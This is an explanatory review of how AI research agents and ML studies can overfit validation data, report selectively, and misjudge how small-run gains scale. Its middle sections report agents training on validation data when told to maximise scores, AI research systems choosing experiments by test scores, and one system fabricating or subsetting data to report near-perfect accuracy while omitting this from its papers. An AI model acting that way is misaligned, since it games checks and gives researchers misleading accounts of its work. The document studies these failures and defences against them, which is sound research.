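### Evidence that reuse does little harm

Researchers have reused a few public test sets for years, choosing each new method partly by the scores of earlier ones. If this had caused severe overfitting, much of the apparent progress on those tests would disappear on new data. Bertran and colleagues summarise two 2019 studies that tested whether it does.

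Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, by following the procedures used for the originals. Models scored noticeably lower on the new images. But improvements on the old test sets mostly carried over to the new ones, which is hard to explain if researchers had merely adapted to the old images. Scores more likely dropped because the new images were somewhat harder.

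Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues studied more than a hundred competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best model for a dataset. Competitors can submit repeatedly and see their scores on a public leaderboard, but a separate test set decides the final ranking. The researchers compared the public scores with the scores on the separate test set and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

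One explanation for these results is that competing models make many of the same mistakes. On 5,000 questions, the score of a model with 90 per cent accuracy has a sampling error of 0.42 points. If two such models are equally good and exactly one of them is right on 5 per cent of the questions, the difference between their scores has a sampling error of only about 0.32 points, compared with 0.6 if their mistakes were independent. Luck therefore inflates the best score less when a search compares similar models.

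Bertran and colleagues propose another explanation, that successful methods are short to describe. A researcher may have seen hundreds of scores, but the winning method often consists of a few familiar choices of architecture, optimizer and learning rate, and a description that short can contain little information specific to one validation set.

They tested this with agents based on Claude Opus on eight datasets, including photographs, census records and text. An agent searched for up to several hundred rounds and saw the validation score of each model. Whenever it found a new best model, another language model summarised the method in at most 32 tokens, and a fresh agent tried to reproduce the result from only the summary and the training data. The reproduction succeeded for 38 of 41 models. The standard for success was generous because it allowed a relative shortfall of 5 per cent, so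 85.5 per cent accuracy would count as matching 90 per cent.

The agents' scores on held-out data are more direct evidence. They rose along with the validation scores on all eight datasets, with no sign of overfitting. Agents that received only the one-bit answers did as well as agents that saw full scores, or slightly better. The detailed scores evidently did not help much, perhaps because the methods the agents were choosing between had large differences.

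The result changed when the researchers gave agents access to the individual validation examples and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. Some agents trained on those examples. For 38 of 102 saved models, the validation score was more than 10 per cent better, in relative terms, than the held-out score. New agents working from short summaries failed to reproduce the validation score of any of these 38 models, so reproduction can serve as a test for this kind of overfitting. The test also wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64 models.

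The reassuring findings from 2019 thus seem to carry over to agents that run hundreds of trials under the conditions of the main experiment, where the agents could not read the validation data and each set had at least 5,000 examples. A search with 16 validation questions lacks the protection of a large set. Bertran and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not rule out that the agents' underlying model had seen some of these public datasets during its training.

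### Validation and test scores on MLE-bench

Earlier results from Kaggle tasks look much less reassuring. In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) ran agents on 22 tasks from MLE-bench, a benchmark of past Kaggle competitions. Each agent had 24 hours and one GPU. It wrote many candidate programs, scored them by cross-validation (training on part of the data and testing on the rest, in rotation) and submitted the one with the best score. They measured success by the share of attempts that would have won a medal.

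In one agent, the medal rate implied by the validation scores kept rising during the day while the true rate levelled off and then fell slightly. The agents had often found a better program than the one they submitted. Toledo and colleagues found that choosing the final submission by its test score would have raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on the agent. For comparison, the best agent's medal rate was 47.7 per cent. This change alone closed the whole gap to an agent that used test scores throughout the search for two of the four agents, and more than 60 per cent of it for the two simplest.

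The gain of 9 to 13 points overstates what better selection could achieve, because choosing by test score is also subject to the winner's curse. Even among equally good programs, the one with the highest test score is the most likely to reach a medal. The same bias affects a remedy in the paper, which is to submit the three programs with the best validation scores and count the best test result. This improved performance by a further 10 per cent, but three entries would have a better chance than one even if the validation scores were uninformative.

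Toledo and colleagues interpreted the gap as overfitting. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by many of the same researchers, disagrees. It points out that the earlier agents split the data and calculated their scores themselves, so one program might look better than another because it had an easier split or because a bug gave it a perfect score.

In the new system, a separate program scores every candidate on the same hidden examples. The system uses 10 per cent of the labelled data to guide the search and another 10 per cent only to choose the final submission. The researchers ran the system on 30 tasks, three times each, and measured its percentile rank, roughly the share of human competitors it would have beaten.

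| Scoring | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| By the agents themselves | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| By a separate program on fixed hidden data | 71.8 | 76.0 |

Two more days of search brought no improvement when agents scored themselves, but the system kept improving when scoring was consistent. With consistent scoring, it also did almost as well when it chose the final submission using the data that had guided the search as when it used untouched data. If the search had overfitted, the untouched data should have led to clearly better choices.

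The comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from removing random variation between splits. Some of the earlier loss may have been systematic error, because hidden labels also prevent agents from cheating and a separate scoring program avoids bugs in the agents' code. But evidence from both groups suggests that reusing a large, hidden validation set is currently a smaller problem than unreliable scoring. Hambardzumyan and colleagues expect that overfitting could become a problem as agents get more compute.

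### Choosing what to report by its test score

A held-out test protects against all of these errors only if the system does not use it to choose among experiments. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out research projects and write papers about them. Both use a language model to judge finished experiments and decide which to develop or report, and in both, this model could see the test scores.

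The researchers invented a task, classifying sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that the systems could not have learned it from the internet. They took five experiments from each of 20 research projects, ranked in the same order by training, validation and test scores. They then made a second version with only the test scores reversed, so the experiment with the best validation score had the worst test score. In each version, each system chose among the five experiments 10 times per project, or 200 times in total. The table shows how often each system chose the experiments with the best and worst training and validation scores.

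| System | Choice | Original test scores | Reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | Best | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory | Worst | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Best | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Worst | 0.0% | 49.0% |

A judge that ignored test scores would have made the same choices in both versions. The AI Scientist v2 chose the experiment with the worst validation score almost half the time when that experiment had the best test score. Luo and colleagues' significance test treats the 200 choices as independent even though they come from only 20 projects, but the shift in choices is too large for this to matter much.

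Once a system has used test scores to choose a model, the chosen model's test score tends to be too high (the winner's curse), and the system needs fresh data to report an unbiased one. This is true even if the judge had a defensible reason to look at test scores, since a model with excellent validation scores and a terrible test score looks suspicious. The experiment shows how the systems choose, but it doesn't measure how much their published scores are inflated. If a system picked the highest test score among five equally good candidates, the formula above would put the overstatement at about 1.2 standard deviations.

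The systems also chose their data in questionable ways. When shown the best previous result on each of 20 benchmarks, The AI Scientist v2 chose from the easiest group 47 per cent of the time, against 18 per cent without this information. In another experiment, the researchers corrupted so many labels that an honest method could reach at most about 70 or 80 per cent accuracy. In four of 20 runs, the system reported accuracies between 97 and 100 per cent. According to the logs, it had used a subset of the data or made up its own, and it sometimes left this out of its papers.

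Readers usually cannot correct for selection because the paper does not list the discarded experiments. Luo and colleagues had a language model look for selective reporting in 200 projects, half of which contained it. From the paper alone, the model was right 53.5 per cent of the time, hardly better than guessing. With the logs and code, it was right 70 per cent of the time, but it still missed a third of the cases and wrongly flagged 27 per cent of the projects without selective reporting.

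### Software that enforces the correction

Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, proposes that the research software itself should count the tests, so that an agent cannot forget or conceal them. Benjamini–Hochberg does not suit this purpose because it needs all the p-values before it accepts anything, and an agent needs a decision after each experiment. Sargsyan uses LORD, a method by Adel Javanmard and Andrea Montanari that treats the permitted error as a budget. Each test spends some of the budget, and each accepted idea earns some back. The p-value limit for test t is

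α_t = γ_t W₀ + (α − W₀) Σ γ_(t−τ_j),

where α is the target false discovery rate, W₀ the initial budget and τ_j the time of the j-th earlier acceptance. The weights γ are fixed in advance, shrink over time and add up to 1.

In Sargsyan's example, α is 0.05 and W₀ is 0.005. The first idea has a limit of 0.00027 and passes with a p-value of 0.00009. This raises the limit for the second idea to 0.00247. The second idea's p-value of 0.048 would pass an ordinary 5 per cent test but fails here. The limit then falls until another idea is accepted, so a run of useless ideas makes it harder for any later idea to pass.

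Sargsyan simulated 2,000 tests, including 200 of ideas that had a real effect. The table also shows results for the two older corrections, calculated for the same distribution of p-values.

| Rule | Real ideas accepted | Share of accepted ideas that are useless |
|---|---|---|
| p-value of at most 0.05 | 128 | 41% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 79 | 4.5% |
| LORD | 58 | 1.1% |
| Bonferroni | 41 | 0.1% |

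LORD rejects more than half of the real ideas that the uncorrected test would accept. About 20 of these are rejected only because LORD decides on each result immediately, since Benjamini–Hochberg would have accepted them once all 2,000 results were in.

To enforce the budget, Sargsyan wrote the controlling software in Haskell, a language with strict rules about how data may flow, and gave it only one function for testing an idea. That function always updates the budget. The agent writes the code that trains a model, but a fixed program runs the statistical test. Each idea also gets its own portion of the validation data, so no earlier score on that data can have influenced the idea. This avoids all reuse but makes each score much noisier. If 100 ideas share 10,000 questions, each is tested on only 100, and an accuracy of 90 per cent then has a sampling error of 3 percentage points.

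A sandbox keeps the validation file away from the agent's code. To test it, Sargsyan told Claude Sonnet 4.6 where the file was and instructed it to write programs that maximise validation accuracy by any available means. Every working program read the file when it was accessible, but none could read it from inside the sandbox. No program written under ordinary instructions tried to read the file. The sandbox is a separate component that the main software does not yet use.

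Sargsyan also proved in Lean that the budget rule limits false discoveries, although the proof covers a slightly weaker form of the guarantee when the limits depend on earlier acceptances. The theorem assumes that the p-values are valid, which Lean cannot check. An early version of the software used a common test that treats overlapping rounds of cross-validation as independent. On a small wine dataset, three of five ideas passed even LORD's strict limits, with p-values below 0.0001. A valid test on separate data gave p-values of at least 0.125 for all five. When neither model was better, the faulty test reported a difference 37 per cent of the time instead of 5 per cent.

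The valid test can detect real improvements when there is enough data. On a larger artificial dataset, it accepted all three real improvements and rejected both useless changes. But it compares only one trained model from each method, so a lucky seed can still produce a tiny p-value for a useless idea. To test the idea itself, the software would need to run each method several times.

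## How gains found in small training runs change at larger scale

A proxy run is a small training run that a researcher uses to judge an idea for a larger one, the target run. An idea may help a model with 100 million parameters but do nothing for one with 10 billion. Repeating the proxy run with a thousand seeds would measure the gain on the small model very precisely, but it still wouldn't show whether the idea helps the large one.

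*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) describes this as the difference between internal and external validity. A controlled comparison of two small models can establish that a change causes the gain in those models (internal validity). Whether the gain carries over to large models is a question of external validity, and the paper points out that answering it requires experiments at a larger scale.

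### When two loss curves cross

As compute increases, a language model's loss usually falls along a smooth curve, which researchers describe with a power law:

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α).

C is the training compute. E is the irreducible loss, which remains no matter how much compute you add, because no model can predict text perfectly. The rest, A·C^(−α), is the reducible loss, which falls faster as compute grows if the exponent α is larger.

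Suppose a new method has a reducible loss of B·C^(−β), and E is the same for both methods. The curves cross where

A·C^(−α) = B·C^(−β).

Multiplying both sides by C^α and dividing by B gives A/B = C^(α−β), so the crossing point is

C* = (A/B)^(1/(α−β)).

If the new method's reducible loss is 2 per cent lower than the baseline's in the proxy run, but its scaling exponent is smaller by 0.004, the two loss curves cross at about 156 times the proxy run's compute, which is (1/0.98)^(1/0.004).

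| Compute, relative to the proxy run | New method's reducible loss, compared with the baseline's |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% lower |
| 10 | 1.1% lower |
| 100 | 0.2% lower |
| 156 | Equal |
| 1,000 | 0.7% higher |
| 10,000 | 1.7% higher |

A factor of 156 is a small increase in compute. Compute grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so a model 12.5 times larger, trained on 12.5 times as much text, uses about 156 times as much. The crossing point is also very sensitive to the exponents. If they differ by 0.002 instead of 0.004, it moves from 156 to about 24,000, and if they differ by 0.008, it moves to about 12.

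The gap in loss between a new method and the baseline can shrink with scale even when the method remains just as valuable. If both have the same scaling exponent, the new method's reducible loss stays 2 per cent lower, but the absolute gap shrinks as the reducible loss falls. Researchers therefore often express a gain as a speedup, the compute that the baseline needs to reach a certain loss divided by the compute that the new method needs. If both exponents are 0.1, a reducible loss that is 2 per cent lower corresponds to a speedup of (1/0.98)^10, or about 1.22, at every scale.

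A gain in a proxy run can persist, fade or reverse in the target run, and some gains appear only at scale:

| Pattern | Curves that would produce it | Result of relying on the proxy run |
|---|---|---|
| The gain persists | The new method starts lower and has the same exponent | Correct acceptance |
| The gain fades | The new method has a head start worth a fixed amount of compute | Acceptance of an idea that hardly matters in the target run |
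| The gain reverses | The new method starts lower but has a smaller exponent | False acceptance |
| The gain appears only at scale | The new method starts higher but has a larger exponent | False rejection |

The advantage from a head start shrinks as compute grows but doesn't become a disadvantage. If the new method behaves like the baseline with c extra units of compute, its reducible loss at compute C is A·(C + c)^(−α), compared with A·C^(−α) for the baseline. The extra units help a lot when C is close to c and hardly at all when C is a thousand times larger. Researchers can discover a false acceptance when the target run disappoints, but they usually don't notice a false rejection because they rarely run rejected methods at the target scale.

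### Badly tuned baselines

Some apparent gains come from tuning the new method better than the baseline. An optimizer has several settings to tune, including the learning rate, the batch size and the weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. Weight decay that suits one optimizer may be far too weak for another.

AdamW has long been the standard optimizer for language models, although developers of many alternatives claimed that theirs were 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Many of those comparisons took AdamW's settings from the published recipe for GPT-3. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2026) found that changing only the learning rate in this recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters, so a weak baseline could account for all of a claimed twofold speedup.

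Giving the Lion and AdamW optimizers the same settings does not make a comparison between them fair. The best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion and about 0.1 for AdamW, so any shared value would put at least one at a disadvantage.

Wen and colleagues tuned AdamW and ten alternatives separately. They changed one setting at a time, kept the new value if it lowered the validation loss by more than 0.003, and continued until no change met that threshold. In one example, doubling the length of the warmup (the opening phase in which the learning rate rises) and halving the batch size lowered AdamW's loss from 3.298 to 3.263. This 0.035 improvement is more than four times the noise floor that Kim and colleagues measured for their language models.

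The researchers also explain how a comparison can mislead even when the baseline has been tuned. The developers of Sophia, another optimizer, had tuned AdamW's learning rate in their own code. But that code did not fully shuffle the training data, which made a much lower learning rate look best. With proper shuffling, Sophia gave no significant speedup over AdamW on models with fewer than 500 million parameters.

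Poor tuning can also hide how a gain changes with scale. In *Tune the Baseline First*, Xin (2026) studied a variant of the newer optimizer Muon that weakens weight decay as the learning rate falls. The table shows the variant's advantage over ordinary Muon in bits per byte, which measures loss per byte of text. Active parameters are those the model uses for any one token.

| Active parameters | Advantage with shared settings | Advantage after tuning both methods |
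|---|---|---|
| 1.9 million | 0.0350 | 0.0036 |
| 3.9 million | 0.0311 | 0.0040 |
| 15 million | 0.0241 | 0.0051 |

With shared settings, the variant seems to have a large advantage that shrinks as models get larger, but after tuning, its advantage is small and grows with model size. Xin explains that the shared settings suit both methods better in larger models, which reduces the baseline's disadvantage. In a fuller search at the smallest size, tuning reduced the speedup from 1.52 to 1.03, but the variant still beat the baseline with all four seeds.

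The growth is uncertain because it is only 0.0015, about twice the standard deviation of such a gap across seeds, and the two larger sizes had only one seed per setting. The models are also tiny. But the experiment shows that even good tuning does not carry over exactly. Settings that Xin extrapolated from the two smaller sizes to the largest raised the loss by 0.0014 for ordinary Muon and 0.0020 for the variant, and errors of this size matter when the advantage is only 0.0051.

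### Optimizers at four model sizes

After tuning the baseline, Wen and colleagues measured how the remaining gains change with model size and amount of training text. They used models with about 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters, and trained them on one to eight times the "Chinchilla" amount of text, which is roughly 20 tokens per parameter. A full search for good settings required too much compute for the largest models, so they predicted those settings from the smaller ones. They checked one prediction with a full search at 1.2 billion parameters, and the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best.

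Speedup was measured in tokens rather than compute, as the number AdamW needs to reach a given loss divided by the number the other optimizer needs. The highest speedup was 1.4, at 130 million parameters. The fastest optimizers, including Muon and Soap, treat each weight matrix as a whole instead of adjusting every number in it separately. Their speedup fell from about 1.3 at intermediate model sizes to about 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters, where a minor modification of AdamW did about as well.

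The remaining speedup did not show up in benchmark scores. After training on 193 billion tokens, the 1.2-billion-parameter models averaged 67.15 per cent on ten benchmarks with AdamW and 66.98 with Muon, a difference that could easily be noise.

Wen and colleagues also fitted curves to the losses of AdamW and Muon. The curves predict that Muon will be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters with the Chinchilla amount of text, so the gain would reverse. This prediction is weak because the model is almost six times larger than any in the study, and a small error in the exponents would greatly change the size at which AdamW overtakes Muon.

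More training text increased the speedup of the best optimizers, whereas more parameters reduced it. Muon was best with one to four times the Chinchilla amount of text, but Soap and another optimizer, Kron, overtook it at eight times. A researcher predicting the outcome of a target run therefore has to consider the ratio of text to parameters as well as the size of the model.

Rankings also changed during training. The loss curves of different optimizers sometimes crossed more than once as the learning rate fell towards the end. Some choices, such as a different weight decay, made the loss fall quickly at first and then level off early. A search that stops unpromising runs halfway to save compute may therefore discard the run that would have finished best.

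### A second study with a different winner

*Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi, 2025) compared 11 optimizers at about the same time as Wen and colleagues and reached a different ranking. The study used roughly 30,000 GPU-hours to train 2,900 models, with most sizes between 124 million and 720 million parameters. At 720 million, the best optimizers were AdEMAMix and MARS, both of which build on AdamW. Wen and colleagues found MARS slower than Muon and did not test AdEMAMix.

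The two groups agree that weight decay is essential and that the learning rate should fall to a very low value by the end of training. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to batch size. Semenov and colleagues did their most thorough tuning on small models with batches of about 16,000 or 131,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. Small batches give noisy gradient estimates, and AdEMAMix and MARS reduce that noise by averaging. Averaging helps less with larger batches because their gradient estimates are already less noisy.

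At larger sizes, Semenov and colleagues used batches of a million tokens, so batch size explains less of the disagreement there. Wen and colleagues point to tuning instead. Their best learning rates at 520 million parameters were 0.004 to 0.008, whereas Semenov and colleagues used 0.001 to 0.002 at 720 million, which they chose partly on the basis of smaller models. Wen and colleagues are one side of the disagreement, and they call their investigation of this explanation initial. Both groups tuned carefully by the standards of the field but still disagree about which of two optimizers is better.

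Semenov and colleagues also found that the ranking of optimizers changed with the length of training. With the smallest batches, six optimizers beat AdamW after a billion tokens, and a version of Muon was the best of them. In longer runs, AdEMAMix came first, AdamW came second, and the version of Muon lost its advantage. The researchers tuned the settings on 2.1 billion tokens and kept them for the longer runs, so some of this change may have happened because the settings no longer suited the optimizers.

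### Muon in larger models

Later results do not show a simple decline in Muon's advantage as models grow. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) compares Muon and AdamW on a model with 72 billion parameters, of which about 8 billion are active for any one token. After a trillion tokens, the model had a lower loss with Muon, even though Muon used batches twice as large and so made fewer updates. This does not directly contradict the predicted reversal at 7 billion parameters, because that prediction assumed 20 tokens per parameter. The larger run used about 125 tokens per active parameter, and Wen and colleagues had found that more text favours Muon over AdamW.

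*Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that Muon's advantage over AdamW persists as image-generation models get larger. At four sizes from 1.3 to 15 billion parameters, Muon had a lower validation loss than AdamW at the same step for most of training. It also improved the best image-quality score by 13 to 19 per cent. But each step takes longer with Muon, and AdamW reached the same intermediate losses in less wall-clock time at all four sizes.

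Even at a fixed scale, the winner of a comparison can depend on what is held equal. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon had lower test loss than AdamW in all 20 paired comparisons on equal data. With equal training time, Muon still led on images, but AdamW led on language. Muon's own calculations took more than half of the training time, though a better implementation could probably reduce this.

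A model with a lower loss after pretraining may not perform better after fine-tuning. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, found that models trained with AdamW do better after fine-tuning than those trained with Muon once the pretraining text exceeds a certain amount. For larger models, the reversal comes at fewer tokens per parameter. A proxy run that uses little pretraining text and skips fine-tuning would therefore favour Muon.

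### A fading gain with a fixable cause

A gain can fade because another part of the model interferes with it. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (Hang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studied the size of a model's random initial weights. The weights came from a bell curve with a standard deviation of d^(−γ), where d is the number of inputs to the layer. The usual choice is γ = 0.5. For a layer with 2,048 inputs, raising γ from 0.5 to 1 reduces the standard deviation from about 0.022 to about 0.0005.

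The smaller weights lowered the validation loss by about 0.05 in a model with 0.1 billion parameters but only by 0.003 at 1.5 billion. Even with a constant speedup, the gain would shrink to about 0.03 if the larger model used 225 times the compute and the scaling exponent was 0.1. The drop to 0.003 means that the method itself had become less useful.

Hang and colleagues traced this to two parts of the model. One is RMSNorm, a step that brings the numbers inside the network to a standard size by dividing them by

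√(v + ε),

where v is their mean square and ε is a tiny constant, commonly 0.00001, which prevents division by zero. When the initial weights are very small, so is v. With a width of 2,048 and γ = 1, v is about 0.00000024 at the start of training, some 40 times smaller than ε. The division then brings the numbers to only 15 per cent of their intended size, compared with 99 per cent for the usual initial weights. In a narrower network with a width of 768, they reach 38 per cent, so the problem gets worse as models grow.

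Reducing ε to 10^(−12) lowered the loss of the 1.5-billion-parameter model by about 0.038 with small initial weights but by only 0.001 with the usual ones.

The other cause is the attention sink, the tendency of a model's attention layers to concentrate on the first token of a text, regardless of what that token is. Small initial weights made this tendency stronger. Hang and colleagues added a gate that lets the model turn down the output of each part of an attention layer. The gate lowered the loss by about 0.047 with small initial weights and 0.004 with the usual ones. These changes add up to a gain from small initialization of roughly 0.08 at 1.5 billion parameters, which is larger than the original gain at 0.1 billion.

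Researchers can often find some adjustment that helps an idea they want to rescue. In this study, the researchers made the same adjustments to the baseline, which hardly benefited, so the recovery does not depend on a weak baseline. They also found the same decline and recovery in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Making the initial weights smaller still, with γ above 1, raised the loss.

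A search that first tested small initialization at 1.5 billion parameters would have measured a gain of 0.003, about the size of the noise floor in some language models, and probably rejected it. So a good idea can also fail a large test if the rest of the program doesn't suit it.

### A gain that persisted

*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* studies a short phase of training on brackets before ordinary training. This phase changes only the starting point of ordinary training, and earlier experiments had used at most 1 billion parameters and fewer than 2 billion tokens. The gain could therefore have been a head start that longer training would erase.

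Training on the bracket language raised benchmark scores by an average of 0.8 points at 500 million parameters, 1.4 at 1 billion and 1.3 at 3 billion across four collections of training text. A control model trained for the same number of extra steps on ordinary text gained almost nothing, which rules out extra training alone as the explanation.

The gain also persisted with longer training. In one pair of runs at 3 billion parameters, the model trained first on brackets averaged 62.3 per cent after 63 billion tokens, while the baseline averaged 62.0 after 84 billion. The brackets therefore saved at least 21 billion tokens, and training on them took about 1 per cent of the compute for a run of 100 billion tokens. At the end of that run the gain was 1.2 points, about the same as after 21 billion tokens.

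At 7 billion parameters the average gain was only 0.6 points, though it was positive all four times the researchers measured it. They suggest the larger model had not trained for long enough, since it saw about 11 tokens per parameter compared with 33 for the smaller one. Its largest gain, 1.0 point, came at the end of training. The gain could also be starting to fade as models get larger, and a single pair of runs isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

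The choice of training text mattered more than the number of parameters. On one of the four collections, the brackets lowered the average by 0.5 points at 1 billion parameters and had no effect at 3 billion. The proportions of web text, mathematics and code did not explain this. Most comparisons used a single seed, so differences between individual collections are uncertain. Even so, a proxy run should use the same kind of text as the target run where possible.

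### Changes to the architecture at 1.2 and 3 billion parameters

Many ideas fail to help even before they are scaled up. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) tested a large number of published changes to the Transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, in one shared codebase, where many of them did not improve results.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated an earlier test of Transformer changes with 19 newer ones. For each change, they trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model and compared its average score on 12 benchmarks with that of three baseline runs. Six changes appeared to help, but only two, Softpick and HybridNorm, were statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction.

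Even these two results are less certain than they appear, because the correction treats a noise floor estimated from three baseline runs as exact, and HybridNorm had only one run. In a separate test with three seeds, Softpick had p = 0.0053, above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0026 for 19 tests.

The researchers then retrained some of the models with 3 billion parameters. HybridNorm's training broke down between steps 2,800 and 3,500 with all three seeds, although the smaller model had trained without trouble. Zhao and colleagues attribute the failure to HybridNorm's arrangement of normalization steps, which can make a network unstable as it gets deeper. The larger model had 28 layers instead of 24. Different settings might have prevented the failure, but the study used the same settings for every model.

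Seven changes that beat the baseline at 1.2 billion parameters also beat it at 3 billion, but their ranking changed. Softpick dropped from first to sixth, and the change that had been sixth rose to first. The rank correlation between the two scales was −0.27, which is compatible with chance for only seven items. Zhao and colleagues conclude that tests at 1.2 billion parameters can show whether a change helps but not which change will help most.

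All seven models' measured gains over the baseline increased at the larger size, from an average of 0.5 points to 1.2. This is weaker evidence that the gains persist than seven separate successes would be, because all seven models were compared with the same baseline run. If that run scored low by chance, all seven gains would be inflated. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole increase, however, because the baseline would have to score about three noise floors too low, assuming the noise floor is the same as at the smaller size.

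The study may also have wrongly rejected HyperConnections, a method that adds extra pathways between layers. It lowered the average by 2 points at 1.2 billion parameters and broke down at 3 billion. Its developers had reported benefits in a far larger model, but Zhao and colleagues implemented only part of the method because their shared code did not support the rest. The experiment cannot show whether the failure came from the model's size or the partial implementation.

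### Gains that appear only at scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that some of the most important advances in language modelling look modest in small runs. It starts from an estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The 2024 paper found that changes in the scaling exponents contributed very little.

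Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce the progress in small models. They removed or replaced one modern component at a time, such as the optimizer or the normalization, and measured how much more compute the model needed. Most changes raised the compute needed by a factor of less than 2. Going from an LSTM, the kind of network that came before the Transformer, to a modern Transformer gave a combined speedup of 7.9 times. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times, so gains measured separately can overlap.

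In experiments with models of several sizes, up to 29 million parameters, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, from a factor of 7.9 at an easy loss target to 29 at a harder one. The gains from most of the smaller improvements to the Transformer did not grow with scale. An early Transformer and a modern one had almost the same scaling exponent, as did models trained with two different optimizers.

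Extending the curves to 2023 training budgets gives a total speedup of 3,360 times. The move from LSTMs to Transformers, a factor of 352, and a better division of compute between parameters and text, a factor of 3.7, together account for 88 per cent of this speedup on a logarithmic scale. In small models, the same decade of research produced a total speedup of less than 100 times, even with generous allowances for changes that the researchers did not test.

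These totals depend on a very long extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues found that the two changes still account for most of the gain if the difference between the exponents is 25 per cent larger or smaller. But they acknowledge that better settings for the LSTM could narrow the gap or change its exponent. They also found little earlier work on how to scale LSTMs, so the baseline may be undertuned here too.

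The finding matters for automated research because an idea with a larger exponent can perform worse than an alternative in small runs and overtake it in larger ones. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility of algorithms that make small models worse and large ones better. Their experiments don't include such a case, since the Transformer already beat the LSTM at the smallest scale they report. The evidence that gains can grow with scale is therefore stronger than the evidence that losses can turn into gains.

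*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme model of the same problem. If T is training compute and A the quality of the algorithms, capability is

min(A, T)·T.

Once A exceeds T, better algorithms have no effect until compute increases enough. In that case, a proxy run could not detect a better algorithm.

The paper offers another explanation for why past progress favoured large models. Developers were increasing compute throughout the period, so they may have found algorithms that work at large scale because those were the ones they needed. If so, the pattern partly reflects what developers were looking for, and an automated search that scores every idea in five-minute runs would tend to find ideas that suit runs of that length.

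## Predicting large runs from a series of small ones

A proxy run measures a gain at only one size. To find out how the gain changes with scale, developers can train a ladder of several small models, each larger than the last, for each method they are comparing. They tune the settings at each size and record the best loss, then fit a curve to each method's losses and extend it to the target size. To check a forecast, they train another model at an intermediate size that was not used in the fit and compare its loss with the curve's prediction.

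### Fitting the curve

The usual formula splits the reducible loss into a part that shrinks as the model grows and a part that shrinks as the training text grows:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and E the irreducible loss. The best-known version comes from the 2022 work by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues that gave the Chinchilla amount of text its name. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate it, gives their fitted numbers:

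L(N, D) = 1.6934 + 406.4/N^0.3392 + 410.7/D^0.2849.

For a model with 400 million parameters trained on 8 billion tokens, the three terms are 1.69, 0.49 and 0.62, which add up to 2.80. For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, they are 1.69, 0.09 and 0.14, which add up to 1.92. Most of the large model's loss is therefore the irreducible 1.69. No small run gets close to that level, so the forecast depends heavily on a number that researchers can only infer from the shape of the curve.

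Fitting means choosing the five numbers E, A, α, B and β so that the curve passes close to the measured losses. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) describes the standard procedure, which measures each error on a logarithmic scale and gives large errors less weight than squaring them would, so one failed run can't dominate the fit. No formula gives the best values directly, so a program starts from a grid of guesses (4,500 in the original version), improves each in small steps and keeps the best result.

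### How errors grow with distance

Suppose the curve is exactly right at the largest small run, but the exponent for compute is off by 0.005. At r times the compute, the forecast of the reducible loss is then off by a factor of r^0.005, which is 1.2 per cent at 10 times the compute, 3.5 per cent at 1,000 times and 7.2 per cent at a million times. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) notes that this uncertainty grows with the logarithm of the distance. Even small errors matter when curves cross. In the earlier example, a difference of 0.004 between two exponents was enough to cancel a 2 per cent advantage at 156 times the compute, so researchers have to know the exponents to within a few thousandths to predict such a crossing.

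Errors in the exponent come from errors in the measured losses, and some of those matter more than others. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give an exact formula for the simplest case, in which E is known and the fit is a straight line through the logarithms of the reducible losses. Number the K sizes from 1 to K, with equal steps between them on a logarithmic scale, and let m = (K + 1)/2 be the middle. An error ε at size j then shifts the forecast at position t by

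ε · [1/K + 12(j − m)(t − m) / (K(K² − 1))].

The table applies this to a ladder with models of 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters.

| Target size | Effect on the forecast if the 34M loss is 1% too high | Effect on the forecast if the 4M loss is 1% too high |
|---|---|---|
| 67 million | 1.0% too high | 0.5% too low |
| 268 million | 1.6% too high | 1.1% too low |
| 8.6 billion | 3.1% too high | 2.6% too low |

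Seed noise alone can cause an error of this size, since a noise floor of 0.008 is 1 per cent of a reducible loss of 0.8.

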